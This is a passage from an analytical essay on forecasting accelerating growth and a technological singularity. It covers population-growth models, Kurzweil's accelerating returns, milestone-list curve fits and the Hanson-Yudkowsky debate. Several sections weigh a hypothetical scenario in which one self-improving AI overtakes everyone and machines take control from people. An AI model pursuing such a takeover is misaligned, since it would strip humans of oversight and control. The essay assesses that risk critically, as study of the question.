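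Roodman also defended Kremer's regression because Kremer had checked for long runs of errors in the same direction, but the results of those checks are not very reassuring. The Durbin–Watson statistic, the standard measure of whether neighbouring errors are related, is about 2 when they are unrelated, but it is 1.10 in Kremer's main regression. Kremer suggested that a break in the series around 200 BCE might explain the low value.

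Garfinkel and Roodman still disagreed about how much a simple model can leave out. Garfinkel pointed out that, with a slight adjustment, Kremer's theory implies that if there had been billions of hunter-gatherers in 10,000 BCE, they would soon have been innovating faster than people do today. He called the example unfair but found it hard to believe that institutions, energy and culture were so secondary. Roodman replied that economists count institutions and culture as part of "technology", and that these too may improve faster when more societies try different arrangements.

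### What the data since 1500 can support

Errors of the size that HYDE's compilers expect would not eliminate the rise in growth after 1500. If the true population in 1700 was 25% below Kremer's figure, annual growth rose from 0.04% between 1500 and 1700 to 0.63% between 1700 and 1900. If it was 25% above, growth rose from 0.29% to 0.38%. In both cases, growth rose again after 1900. An error in the 1500 figure could remove the first increase only if the true population was little more than half of Kremer's number. So the growth rate of world population did rise for several centuries along with population, as the theory of people and ideas predicts.

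With only that record, however, forecasters have just one long acceleration to study, and nobody can tell from a single case whether it continued an older trend or was a one-time change. Roodman's estimate of B loses most of the 12,000 years of data behind it. The farming revolution still had large consequences, but forecasters can no longer extrapolate from its growth rate.

In *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky's best guess is that the premodern data fit an accelerating curve, though ambiguously. If they turned out not to, he would replace Roodman's projection with Hanson's growth modes, which also imply a drastic acceleration within a century or so. The theoretical case for explosive growth would lose some historical support but survive, because it comes from economic models of what happens when machines do all the research and production.

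The second part of this reply is stronger than the first. Hanson's figures for farming come from De Long, who took his population figures from Kremer, so anyone who rejects the ancient data also loses the measured speed-up from hunting to farming. Garfinkel's remark that, if growth has jumped twice, the chance of at least one more jump should be above one half has the same problem, because only one of the two jumps is well measured. The estimate also has no time limit. Karnofsky's more modest claim, that faster growth should not be dismissed as unprecedented, needs only the industrial revolution as evidence.

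Using only the better data also gives more weight to the recent slowdown. World population has doubled a little more than four times since 1500, and about one and a half of those doublings came after the growth rate peaked in the 1960s.

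## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the lists of historical milestones

The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues from the history of technology instead of from population or output. He uses a century of figures on the cost of computing, which are far more reliable than any estimate of ancient population. He also uses lists of major events, from the origin of life to the internet, that seem to come faster and faster.

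### A cascade of S-curves

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that the life cycle of a single method follows an S-curve. As one method levels off, he says, engineers turn to another that can go further, and the successive S-curves together form a continuing exponential.

The sequence accelerates because the products of each stage become tools for the next. For example, engineers design chips on computers, so better chips help them design the next ones. Kurzweil calls this the law of accelerating returns. He also applies it to biological evolution, because DNA and, later, brains sped up the changes that followed.

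Computing is Kurzweil's main example. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors that fit on a silicon chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil argues that silicon chips were the fifth technology in a longer trend, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars, for 49 machines built during the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by 2001, so the percentage growth rate was itself rising.

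He explains this with a short model:

V = C₁·W

rate of increase of W = C₂·N·V

V is computing power per dollar, W is knowledge of how to build computers, N is spending on computing, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If spending stays constant, V grows exponentially. If spending grows exponentially, so does the growth rate of V, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. This curve stays finite at every date, unlike a hyperbola. For Kurzweil, the singularity is a period when change is so fast that it looks like a break in history to people who have not enhanced their minds.

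The model assumes that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge. Fisher and Severini cite evidence that research productivity instead halves about every 13 years.

### From cheap computing to a singularity in 2045

Kurzweil relates computing power to intelligence by estimating the capacity of the brain. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 20 million billion calculations a second. On his curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023, and the capacity of all human brains combined around 2049. He points out that a large error in the estimate moves these dates by only a few years. This is true if computing power doubles every year, because a tenfold error then moves the dates by a little over three years. If doubling takes three years, the same error moves them by ten.

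Kurzweil calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence, and in Edge's *The Singularity* he says the software is "more controversial". In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected the software to come largely from studying the brain, because the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year. He predicted that researchers would have effective models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and that by the end of that decade computers would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversing with both. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives Kurzweil's two best-known predictions, which are that an AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. Kurzweil calls the second event the Singularity.

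The data on the 49 machines measure only the speed of past computers. They can't show that another method will follow silicon, that brain scans will supply the software, or that other technologies improve as computing does. In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) objects most strongly to the last claim, which he describes as extrapolating an extrapolation. He also argues that Moore's law held partly because the chip industry adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums to keep to it. Few other technologies have had such a plan.

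Nordmann's example is communication between brains and computers. In 2002, people could send a computer two bits a minute this way, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts projected that such links would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann called this a fantasy, because sending each bit took great concentration. In 2023, teams at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco reported implants that decode attempted speech at 62 and 78 words a minute. That is about half the speed of ordinary conversation, so the projection was too optimistic but closer than Nordmann expected.

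Some of Kurzweil's examples are good. In 1990, biochemists had spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many doubted that they could finish within 15 years. They did, because their reading speed kept doubling. The internet had only tens of thousands of host computers in 1985, but the number was doubling every year, and a decade later there were millions. Both forecasts were about a quantity that people were counting, and they covered only 10 or 15 years.

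Kurzweil's broadest claim is that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. That figure counts each decade at the rate it reaches by its end. Smooth doubling gives about 14,800 years. Nobody can check either number, because there is no agreed unit of progress.

### How the dated forecasts stand in 2026

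Kurzweil expected supercomputers to match his figure for the brain by 2010, and they did so in 2012 or 2013. His forecast for $1,000 machines missed by much more. In 2022, $1,000 from 2001 was worth about $1,650, roughly the launch price of Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that can also run AI programs. It does about 83 trillion calculations a second at standard precision, about 1/240 of Kurzweil's figure for the brain. At the lower precision that many AI programs use, it is about eight times faster, but still reaches only about 1/30 of that figure.

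Growth in computing speed per dollar has slowed to about its pace in the 1940s. Between Nvidia's GTX 580 of 2010 and the RTX 4090 of 2022, speed per dollar rose about 22-fold after inflation, doubling every 2.7 years. Kurzweil's fitted curve rises more than 4,000-fold over those twelve years. Under his model, growth should have sped up in this period, because people were spending more and more on computing.

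Kurzweil's forecasts about AI have done better. In 2001 he expected computers to read and understand documents on their own by the second decade of the century, and then to read all the world's literature. Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, appeared near the end of that decade and have since passed short versions of the Turing test. The 2029 forecast is still open but no longer looks far-fetched, since AI systems now do a wide range of skilled intellectual work. Robots, however, are still well behind people at everyday physical tasks.

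However, AI did not get this far in the way Kurzweil described. In 2005 he expected a detailed understanding of every region of the brain within two decades, and nobody has one. The leading AI systems learned from text and other data in data centres that cost billions of dollars, not on cheap machines running a copy of the brain's design. So his forecast of AI's abilities has held up better than the trend and the method he based it on. The forecast's success may reflect good judgement or luck, but it is weak evidence for the law.

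Outside computing, the dates Kurzweil predicted have mostly been too early. At a conference in 2003, the biologist James Watson predicted that within 50 years people would have drugs that let them eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that such drugs, which would block a gene in fat cells, were five to ten years away. They did not arrive, and the successful weight-loss drugs of the 2020s work mainly by making people want less food. Kurzweil also expected the 2020s to bring devices that could build almost any product from cheap raw materials, but nothing like them exists.

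### When do the curves level off?

The forecaster Theodore Modis disputes Kurzweil's view that technology advances exponentially, and thinks the whole sequence is an S-curve too. According to Fisher and Severini, he argues that anything subject to competition eventually meets natural limits or diminishing returns, as an animal population does when it fills its habitat.

Kurzweil answers that they disagree only about when the curve will level off. He concedes that matter and energy can support only so much computing, and in 2001 he expected this limit to become important within a couple of centuries. The shape of the curve so far can't settle the disagreement about timing.

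A forecast of human-level AI depends mainly on whether progress levels off before or after that point. Progress could follow an S-curve and still transform the world if the curve flattened well above human ability. Kurzweil's forecast would fail if the curve flattened just below that level, even if progress had been exponential until then.

The cascade also needs a new method each time an old one reaches its limits. In computing, a new method has taken over four times, which is some reason to expect a fifth. But Kurzweil chose computing because it had kept improving. Passenger aircraft got steadily faster until the jets of about 1960 but have hardly sped up since, because no faster method has been profitable. A fair count of how often successors appear would have to include such cases.

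Modis's argument has a similar problem. Fisher and Severini object that he treats S-curves as a natural law and so assumes the limit he needs to show.

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden devoted the last chapter of her 2018 introduction to AI to the singularity, and spent most of it on obstacles that she thinks believers misunderstand. She is also sceptical of long-term technological forecasting in general. That scepticism applies to Modis as much as to Kurzweil, since a forecast that growth will level off is also long-range. The economist Daron Acemoglu takes a similar view in practice by limiting his estimate of AI's effects to the next ten years.

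Kurzweil's record gives some support to Boden's doubt, because he was wrong about the hardware and the method even where the outcome came close to his forecast. But her doubt is no reason to expect AI to stay below human level. It also weakens as the forecast date approaches, since a forecast for 2029 was long-range in 2005 but no longer is in late 2026.

### Turning a list of events into a curve

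Kurzweil's other evidence covers billions of years. He took a list of major events in the history of life and technology and plotted the time from each event to the next against how long ago it happened, using logarithmic scales for both. The points fall near a straight line. To answer the criticism that he had picked events that suited his argument, he plotted 15 lists together, including ones from *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points were more scattered but followed the same trend. Kurzweil also used 28 "canonical milestones" that Modis had made by merging the lists into clusters.

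Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, turned the intervals into rates by dividing one by the number of years to the next event. In Modis's list, for example, the industrial revolution falls in 1775 and modern physics in 1900, so the rate in 1775 was 1/125, or 0.008 milestones a year. The best fit to the 27 milestones that he used was

rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

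where t is the calendar year. This means that the wait for the next milestone is always about half of the time left until 2029. Kurzweil had called the pattern exponential, but this curve is a hyperbola, with infinitely many milestones before 2029.

| Milestone in Modis's list | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Years by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mammals | 210 million | 71 million | 102 million |
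| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 1.1 million |
| Invention of agriculture | 11,000 | 6,100 | 5,400 |
| Renaissance and printing press | 539 | 314 | 277 |
| Industrial revolution | 225 | 125 | 124 |
| Transistor and structure of DNA | 50 | 45 | 38 |

The formula accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the rates, but it is less precise than that sounds. The intervals range from six billion years to 45 years, so the formula can be wrong about one of them by 50% with almost no effect on that percentage.

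Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, compiled a separate list of 20 events, mostly from Russian books and articles. Korotayev found that Panov and Modis had no sources in common and agreed on both the name and the date of only one event. Yet the best fit to Panov's list was almost the same:

rate = 1.886/(2027 − t)

In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) take these two fits as the standard description of the pattern and try to explain it.

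### How choosing events can create the pattern

Suppose that one important event took place every century for the last 6,400 years, with no acceleration. A historian writing in 2000 makes a short list of these events, picking more from recent times because they seem more important and are better recorded. She keeps those from 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,600, 3,200 and 6,400 years ago.

| Years before 2000 | Years to the next event on her list | Apparent events per 1,000 years | True events per 1,000 years |
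|---|---|---|---|
| 6,400 | 3,200 | 0.3 | 10 |
| 3,200 | 1,600 | 0.6 | 10 |
| 1,600 | 800 | 1.25 | 10 |
| 800 | 400 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 400 | 200 | 5 | 10 |
| 200 | 100 | 10 | 10 |

Her list fits the formula 2/(2000 − t) perfectly. The rate seems to have risen 32-fold, and the formula puts the singularity in the year she is writing. A historian with the same habit writing in the year 1000 would have found a singularity in that year. The constant in her formula, 2, lies between the constants for the two real lists.

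The real lists show signs of this habit. One of Modis's milestones, dated 430 million years ago, combines the Cambrian explosion (the rapid appearance of most major groups of animals) with the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, changes that took more than 200 million years. Panov dates the Cambrian explosion alone more than 100 million years earlier. Modis also lists no milestone between the rise of Islam and the Renaissance, a gap of 900 years in which people invented gunpowder and movable type.

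Comparing many lists protects against one author's quirks but not against a habit that all the authors share. Korotayev had "lots of complaints" about how Modis and Panov chose, described and dated their events, and began to take the pattern seriously only when both lists gave nearly the same equation. But very different events could produce the same curve either because history follows a deep law or because of the way people make lists.

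Nordmann chooses different milestones and reaches a different conclusion. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aircraft, nuclear power, computers, antibiotics and most vaccines. He was born in 1956 and thinks he has seen much less change. One reader of his article answered with a very long list of inventions since 1957, from pocket calculators to satellite navigation, but neither of them had a rule for how much an invention should count.

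Patent records, which nobody selects by hand, give a different result from the lists of milestones. Bellina and colleagues found that the number of US patents has grown exponentially since the late nineteenth century, with no sign of a singularity. Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, because laws and business habits affect how many people apply for, but the records do not leave out old patents because they seem less important today.

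Technology plainly changes faster now than it did in the Stone Age, even allowing for the selection problem. But that problem undermines both the smoothness of the curve and the date at its end, and forecasters need both to predict when anything will happen.

Estimated dates for the singularity vary widely. Panov's own method gave 2004 for his list. Bellina and colleagues got 2016 for the same list, give or take three years, and 2058 for Modis's, give or take 18. They say the date depends strongly on where the data end. Part of the gap between their 2058 and Korotayev's 2029 seems to come from a mistake, because they count Modis's dates back from 2020 while Modis counted from 2000. Their version therefore puts the discovery of DNA's structure too late, around 1970. Correcting the starting year moves their estimate from 2058 to 2038.

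Events since the lists ended can't refute the formula, because nobody fixed in advance what counts as a milestone. Starting from Modis's last milestone, the internet and the sequencing of the genome in about 1995, the formula predicts the next four in 2011, 2020, 2024 and 2026, each comparable to the industrial revolution. An enthusiast could count advances in AI as most of these milestones, while a sceptic could reject them all.

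### Takeoff or turning point?

Kurzweil treats the steepening curve as the approach to a takeoff, in which machines improve their own designs faster than unaided people can follow. Korotayev accepts the curve but thinks the years around 2029 mark a turning point, after which the pace of change will slow for a long time. He thinks this slowdown has already begun. According to Korotayev, Modis also puts the fastest growth in complexity at around 2000.

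Korotayev's main reason is the 1960 population formula, which has the same mathematical form and almost the same date. Population growth stopped following that formula in the early 1970s, decades before the date at which the formula gives an infinite population. He also cites Alexey Fomin's calculations connecting the two curves. From one of Panov's milestones to the next, world population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8, and the intervals between milestones shrank by about the same factor. The rate of milestones in human history therefore seems to have been proportional to the number of people.

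However, that relation does not support the claim that change is already slowing. World population is still rising, so milestones should be arriving more often than ever. Their rate would level off when population does, and fall only if population fell. Korotayev has to rely on separate evidence about economic growth and research for that claim.

Bellina and colleagues reject the comparison for another reason. The population formula describes how many people there are, while the milestone formula describes how often events occur, and they think different processes produced the two curves. They also find no support in the curve for predicting either a takeoff or a slowdown. Predicting a takeoff requires assuming that the growth will continue, and the equation doesn't include the limits on growth that someone would need to know to predict a slowdown.

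### A version that never becomes infinite

Their own explanation comes from the biologist Stuart Kauffman's idea of the "adjacent possible", that new things arise as combinations of existing ones. Three existing elements offer seven possibilities (three single elements, three pairs and one triple), and M elements offer 2^M − 1. Larger combinations are harder to achieve, so the model multiplies the chance of success by a number α, below 1, for each element involved. Adding up all the combinations gives

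rate of new milestones ≈ ν·(1 + α)^M

where ν is a constant that sets the timescale. Each milestone therefore multiplies the rate by 1 + α, which is 1.67 for Modis's list and 1.84 for Panov's.

If M can change continuously, a hundredth of a milestone speeds up the arrival of the next hundredth. The feedback has no delay, and the solution is a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. But milestones come whole. In the discrete version of the model, time moves in steps and the rate stays fixed during each step. The number of milestones can grow enormously, but it is finite after any finite number of steps. With Modis's list, this version puts the next milestones in 2045 and 2065, so the second comes after the date at which the continuous version breaks down. (Both would be 20 years earlier with Modis's own dating.)

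The singularity disappears only if the steps have a minimum length. Bellina and colleagues got the dates 2045 and 2065 by making each step last until the next milestone. With their figures, each wait is then about two-thirds as long as the one before: 45 years, 30, 20, 13 and so on. Those waits add up to a finite total, so infinitely many milestones would occur by about 2103. The singularity still occurs, but 45 years later. If each step lasted at least a year, for example, it would never occur. A delay also prevents the singularity in Roodman's model of world output.

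### Running a trend backwards

Nobody can yet check what these curves predict, but extending a trend into the past can produce a result that other evidence contradicts. *Life Before Earth* (Sharov and Gordon, 2013) measures the complexity of major groups of organisms by the length of their functional DNA, excluding repeated sections, and plots it against the time when each group first appeared. The points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with complexity doubling about every 376 million years. Extended back to a single pair of DNA letters, the line puts the origin of life 9.7 billion years ago, give or take 2.5 billion, although the Earth is only 4.5 billion years old.

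Sharov and Gordon think the line is accurate and conclude that life began elsewhere and later reached the Earth. They accept that the way animals and plants look can change in bursts, but argue that functional complexity grows more steadily because each new function takes a long time to develop by trial and error. They think the earliest evolution was probably even slower than the line implies, since the first organisms lacked the well-tuned chemistry of modern cells. Other biologists have suggested that early life instead evolved unusually fast because it had no competitors.

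Their own figures show that the rate can change. Complexity doubled two to three times more slowly in bacteria and archaea (another group of single-celled organisms) than in the group that includes plants and animals. They also estimate that, with language, books and computers, the functional complexity of humans now doubles about every 20 years, nearly 19 million times faster than their rate for DNA. If new ways of storing information could speed up growth that much, complexity could also have grown at a different rate under the chemistry of the first organisms.

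Extrapolating the growth of functional DNA back from later organisms is poor evidence that life came from space, though it may have. The simpler explanation is that the growth rate was different before the data begin. Functional DNA grew at a roughly constant percentage rate for billions of years, while the lists of milestones show continual acceleration over the same period.

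## From apes to humans to machines: the argument from past gains in intelligence

The lists of milestones put the first mammals and the printing press on one curve. Another argument starts from the fact that natural selection produced the mammals and people produced the press. Natural selection produced new designs slowly, animals with brains could adapt faster, and people, who plan ahead and learn from one another, were faster still. On this argument, machines that think better than people should speed up change again, and might do to people what people did to the other apes.

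### The argument in steps

1. Natural selection improves designs slowly, because it works only through which organisms survive and breed.
2. Brains let animals adapt within a lifetime, and human thought and culture made invention far faster than evolution.
3. So a more capable designer speeds up change.
4. Machines will become more capable designers than people.
5. So change will speed up again, by a large factor.

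Few people dispute the history in steps 1 and 2. Step 3 is the inductive step, since it generalizes from a few past cases. Step 4 needs evidence from AI research, because nothing in natural history shows that people can build such machines. Some writers also claim that the new designers take control from the old ones, which goes beyond the five steps.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gives the best-known version of this argument. Vinge wrote that natural selection can test a variation only by having some animal live or die with it, whereas people can simulate the test in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines, he argued, would run such simulations much faster still. He concluded that the coming change would make the future as radically different from the human past as people are from other animals.

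He said he would be surprised if machines of greater than human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based those dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware, because the evolutionary comparison doesn't give any.

Vinge also distinguished a mind that is faster than a human one from a mind of a better kind. A dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years of experience without reaching a single human insight. The step from apes to people was a change of kind, so it is a precedent for the better kind of mind. Vinge admitted that it is hard to say precisely what such a mind would be like.

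Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the argument further in a 2008 blog debate with Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts and some later exchanges. ("Foom" is slang for a very sudden rise in an AI's abilities.) Yudkowsky treats evolution and human thought as two ways of finding good designs among a vast number of useless ones. Evolution needs hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a complex new organ, whereas a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

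Yudkowsky's main addition is to separate the designer from the things designed. When evolution produces a better cat, natural selection goes on working as before. When people make a discovery, their brains keep the same structure as the first farmers' brains. Exceptions are rare. Sexual reproduction changed how evolution works, and writing and science changed how people think, though only shallowly. He argues that even these small changes opened new epochs. An AI that could rewrite its own program would be changing the designer all the time, which has never happened before.

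Yudkowsky illustrates the danger of relying on precedent with an imaginary conversation, set before human history, between two observers who have seen evolution but no intelligence. One suggests that brains with language might design complex machines within centuries. The other finds this absurd, since animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without doing so. The sceptic reasons well from the available record but is wrong. However, Yudkowsky wrote the dialogue knowing what happened, and an equally sensible sceptic would have been right about most of the revolutions that people have predicted.

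### A dispute about which cases count

Both debaters expected machine intelligence to matter enormously and thought it more likely than not to arrive within a century. They disagreed about what to compare it with. Hanson put AI in a series with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, because each of those suddenly and lastingly sped up the growth of the world's overall capacity. He called this series a weak but useful guide to how often such events happen, what causes them and how widely people share the gains.

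Yudkowsky replied that no single method suits every forecast. Engineers can calculate the path of the first moon rocket before launch because they understand each part precisely. For a familiar kind of project, the record of similar projects is a better guide than a detailed plan. But when the underlying causes change, he argued, that record also becomes unreliable, and forecasters can only reason about the new causes and draw loose conclusions where the evidence strongly favors one side. Human engineers produced Moore's law, for example, so he argued against extending it unchanged into a period when the engineers are machines that think a million times faster. He predicted only that progress should speed up, and gave no rate.

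Hanson answered that people understand everything new through concepts they already have, and that which comparison is useful depends on the purpose. A hammer is like a mask when choosing what to hang on a wall, and like a lightning rod when deciding what not to hold up in a storm. For an event that raises the world's capacity to grow, he thought the best concepts came from economics, where thousands of researchers had tested them over decades. Yudkowsky's concepts were his own and mostly untested. Hanson's rule was to test ideas on nearby cases, where evidence is plentiful, before applying them to distant ones. He has kept to this rule, and *Vet Abstractions*, on Overcoming Bias, describes the use of untested concepts as his main criticism of discussions of AI risk.

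Hanson tried such a test himself. He reasoned that if changes to the designer matter most, the largest speed-ups in history should coincide with them. The arrival of human culture should then have produced a much larger speed-up than farming or industry, but in his growth data the three are similar in size. Writing did not cause farming either, since few early farmers could write and what they wrote did not help them farm. He counted perhaps two of five dramatic events in the early fossil record, from the first cells to the first animals, as changes in how evolution works.

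Yudkowsky objected that growth in numbers is a poor measure of progress in design. Suppose a new kind of wolf uses 10% more energy and is 20% better at hunting. It will replace the old kind, but if the supply of prey is fixed, the wolf population will fall even though the design has improved. The objection is fair, but a theory that makes no prediction about the measurable record gets no support from that record. Hanson made this point when he said that if Yudkowsky could not connect his concepts to history, he hoped there was some other data to connect them to.

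The most awkward question for Hanson was how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only concepts tested before humans existed. He conceded that such observers might not have had enough evidence to do this well. His own concepts have a similar limit, because economists have tested them only on economies in which people did all the research, before any shift to machines doing it.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that the same data can confirm several rules. Moore's law might describe computing power as a function of time, of money spent on research, or of the work of human minds. All three descriptions fit the past, but they make different predictions once machines do the research. This is a practical case of Goodman's "grue" problem. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* similarly objects that Hanson gives no rule for when his extrapolation applies. A nuclear war could change the growth of the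 world economy within minutes, and nobody would call that impossible just because earlier economic transitions were slower.

When asked, Hanson put the chance that his series would break at between a quarter and a half, so he didn't treat it as a law. The two men therefore disagreed more about what to rely on when precedent might fail than about whether it can fail.

### The two forecasts and events up to 2026

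Hanson expected brain emulations to arrive first, in roughly two to six decades. He thought that once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try. Ideas would leak between them, most gains would come from many small improvements, and the leading group would be unlikely to stay much more than a year ahead. The world economy would then settle into a new, faster rate of growth.

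Yudkowsky expected researchers to write an AI directly, without copying a brain. A small group of programmers would be enough to teach it. At some point it would become able to improve itself, and its abilities would then increase sharply, perhaps over a week or perhaps over two years. Because AI designs differ so much, other AIs mostly couldn't use its improvements, and one AI could end up more powerful than everyone else. Hanson put the chance of such a sudden takeover below 1% and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

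Nobody has come close to emulating a human brain, and machine learning has instead produced systems with a wide range of abilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* already treated Hanson's forecast as less relevant for this reason a few years ago. In 2008 Hanson also agreed with most older AI researchers that success by direct programming was many decades off, a forecast that now looks far too slow.

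Hanson's account of the competition has done much better. Several companies in the United States and China have systems of broadly similar ability. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind most language models, and their rivals adopted it. Hanson predicted in 2011 that the abilities of advanced machines would come mainly from vast amounts of knowledge and computing power, with new designs adding little. Both have mattered as much as he said, although the transformer's design contributed more than he expected. The systems also acquired their knowledge differently from the way he imagined. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff typed in facts by hand. Yudkowsky said he would not fear Cyc even on a computer the size of the Moon, and he was right that typing in facts would not produce a mind that learns.

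Yudkowsky also said in advance what would count against his view. It would count against him to some degree if programmers with only partial understanding pushed an AI smoothly up to average human ability while it remained unable to improve itself, which he thought unlikely. That scenario describes the years up to 2026 fairly well, except that AI systems now help to develop their successors. He ruled out a longer version, in which researchers push an AI past the level of a very clever person and it still neither understands its own workings nor takes off. AI has moved some way towards this second scenario, but its abilities are too uneven for anyone to say whether it has happened.

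The absence of a takeover is only weak evidence about who was right. Even if everyone could be certain that none would ever happen, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance would have put 90% on the correct outcome, and one who gave it 1% would have put 99% on it, which favours the second by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.

The two schools differed more clearly on a narrower forecast. In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano, who expects more gradual progress, each predicted when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance by the end of 2025. Christiano first said under 4%, then raised this to 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. On the later figures, the result favours Yudkowsky by about two to one. It is evidence that abilities can arrive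 sooner than trends suggest, but that is a much weaker claim than that one AI will suddenly overtake the world.

### Chimpanzees and people

Yudkowsky argues mainly from the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. The two lineages separated only a few million years ago and still share about 95% of their genes, yet only humans build nuclear reactors. He offers several possible explanations. One improvement may have led to another, as a better understanding of others led to language, and language to politics, which rewarded cleverness. Or a last small change may have completed a mechanism that was nearly working. He admits that the fossils do not show which explanation is right, and that he is generalising from a sample of one.

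In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that intelligence did not become drastically harder to improve on the way to the human level. If each gain had been much harder than the last, evolution should have needed far longer for the later steps. But getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus*.

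Fossils roughly support this for brain size. Typical brain volumes were about 450 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus* (earliest known fossils about 4.2 million years old), 900 in *Homo erectus* (2 million) and 1,350 in modern humans (300,000). The brain therefore gained 450 cubic centimetres in 2.2 million years and another 450 in the next 1.7 million. Growth sped up slightly in absolute terms but slowed in percentage terms, since the brain first doubled and then grew by half. Neither measure suggests that evolution had reached a limit, but volume is only a proxy for ability, and selection for intelligence may have become stronger. In the debate, Hanson replied that a fourfold difference in brain size between chimpanzees and people was far too little evidence to rule out diminishing returns.

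Christiano accepts that the chimpanzee comparison is awkward for anyone who expects gradual change. He argues that chimpanzees did not survive by inventing technology, so evolution was not selecting for that ability and easy improvements to it remained. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs excellent products for years without a sales department, then opens one and sees sales leap. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful, so they should find the easy improvements early and leave less room for a leap.

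Yudkowsky grants part of this, but replies that people also became general thinkers by accident. Selection for making hand axes and outwitting neighbours produced brains that could later do nuclear physics. An AI company could likewise develop a general ability by accident while training for something else. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, concluded that the comparison deserves little weight either way.

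Recent AI supports his caution, because it has gained abilities in nearly the reverse of the order in which evolution produced them. Programs could write essays and solve hard mathematical problems while robots still struggled to move through a cluttered room, which any chimpanzee can do. AI was therefore never at a chimpanzee's level, and its history contains no step from that level to a person's. The human line took up about 7 of the last 500 million years of animal evolution. If AI had followed the same timetable, that step would have taken about one year of its seventy-year history.

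### One clever mind or a powerful society

Hanson attributes human success mainly to culture. Language and free hands let people pass on skills more precisely than chimpanzees can. Culture brings small benefits until there is enough to support it, then very large ones, so a modest difference between brains could lead to an enormous difference in power. According to AI Impacts, he has said his mind could be changed by evidence of important design differences between human and other primate brains, or of single large innovations that transformed a system's performance.

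Vinding distinguishes two meanings of "intelligence" that accounts of this history tend to conflate: an individual's mental ability, and the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which societies can have as well as individuals. No individual can send a spacecraft to the Moon, for example. That takes clever engineers, as well as mines, factories and power stations, and thousands of people who know how to run them.

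People today do not seem to have larger or more advanced brains than people had 20,000 years ago, and some groups then may have had brains 15–20% larger. Nearly all the growth in human power since then came from better tools and more shared knowledge. Vinding concludes that an AI with greater mental ability than any person would remove only one of many limits on progress, and that growth would continue much as before.

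Vinding's distinction between minds and culture weakens the comparison with apes, which sets modern civilisation against a chimpanzee. The difference between one person and one chimpanzee is much smaller, and a person who grew up alone in a forest would not build a reactor. Greater mental ability could still matter a great deal now, though. The first modern humans had to build up a culture from almost nothing, which took hundreds of thousands of years. AI systems begin with access to most of what people have written, and they can use existing factories and laboratories. Because the past gain came from minds and culture together, we can't infer from it how much an increase in mental ability would add to a culture this large.

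### Counting the cases

Three claims are easy to confuse here: that change became faster, that a new kind of designer made it faster, and that earlier agents lost control as a result. The evidence is much stronger for some of them than for others.

| Transition | Did change become faster? | Was there a new kind of designer? | Did earlier agents lose control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First living things | Yes | Yes | There were none |
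| Animal brains | Probably | Partly | No |
| Human minds and culture | Yes | Yes | Yes, many other species |
| Farming | Yes | No | Some groups of people did |
| Industry | Yes | No | Some groups of people did |

Four or five transitions made change faster, although the early ones are doubtful. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson suggested that growth eras might include one for animal brains and one for the universe before the first animals, but called both very speculative. A new kind of designer appeared twice, or three times if animal brains count. One reason not to count them, according to Yudkowsky, is that what a cat learns disappears when it dies, so cats' learning never builds up.

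Among these past transitions, only the rise of humans involved one kind of agent taking control from others. Farming and industry sped up change, but the same species stayed in charge. Natural selection had no aims and no control to lose, so the sequence from evolution to people to machines contains at most one replacement, that of people by machines.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a way to turn such small counts into probabilities. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an event with a fixed but unknown chance p of happening on each trial, and treated every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the outset. After n trials in which the event happened every time, each value of p gets a weight in proportion to p^n. Averaging p with those weights gives the chance of another success:

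chance = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

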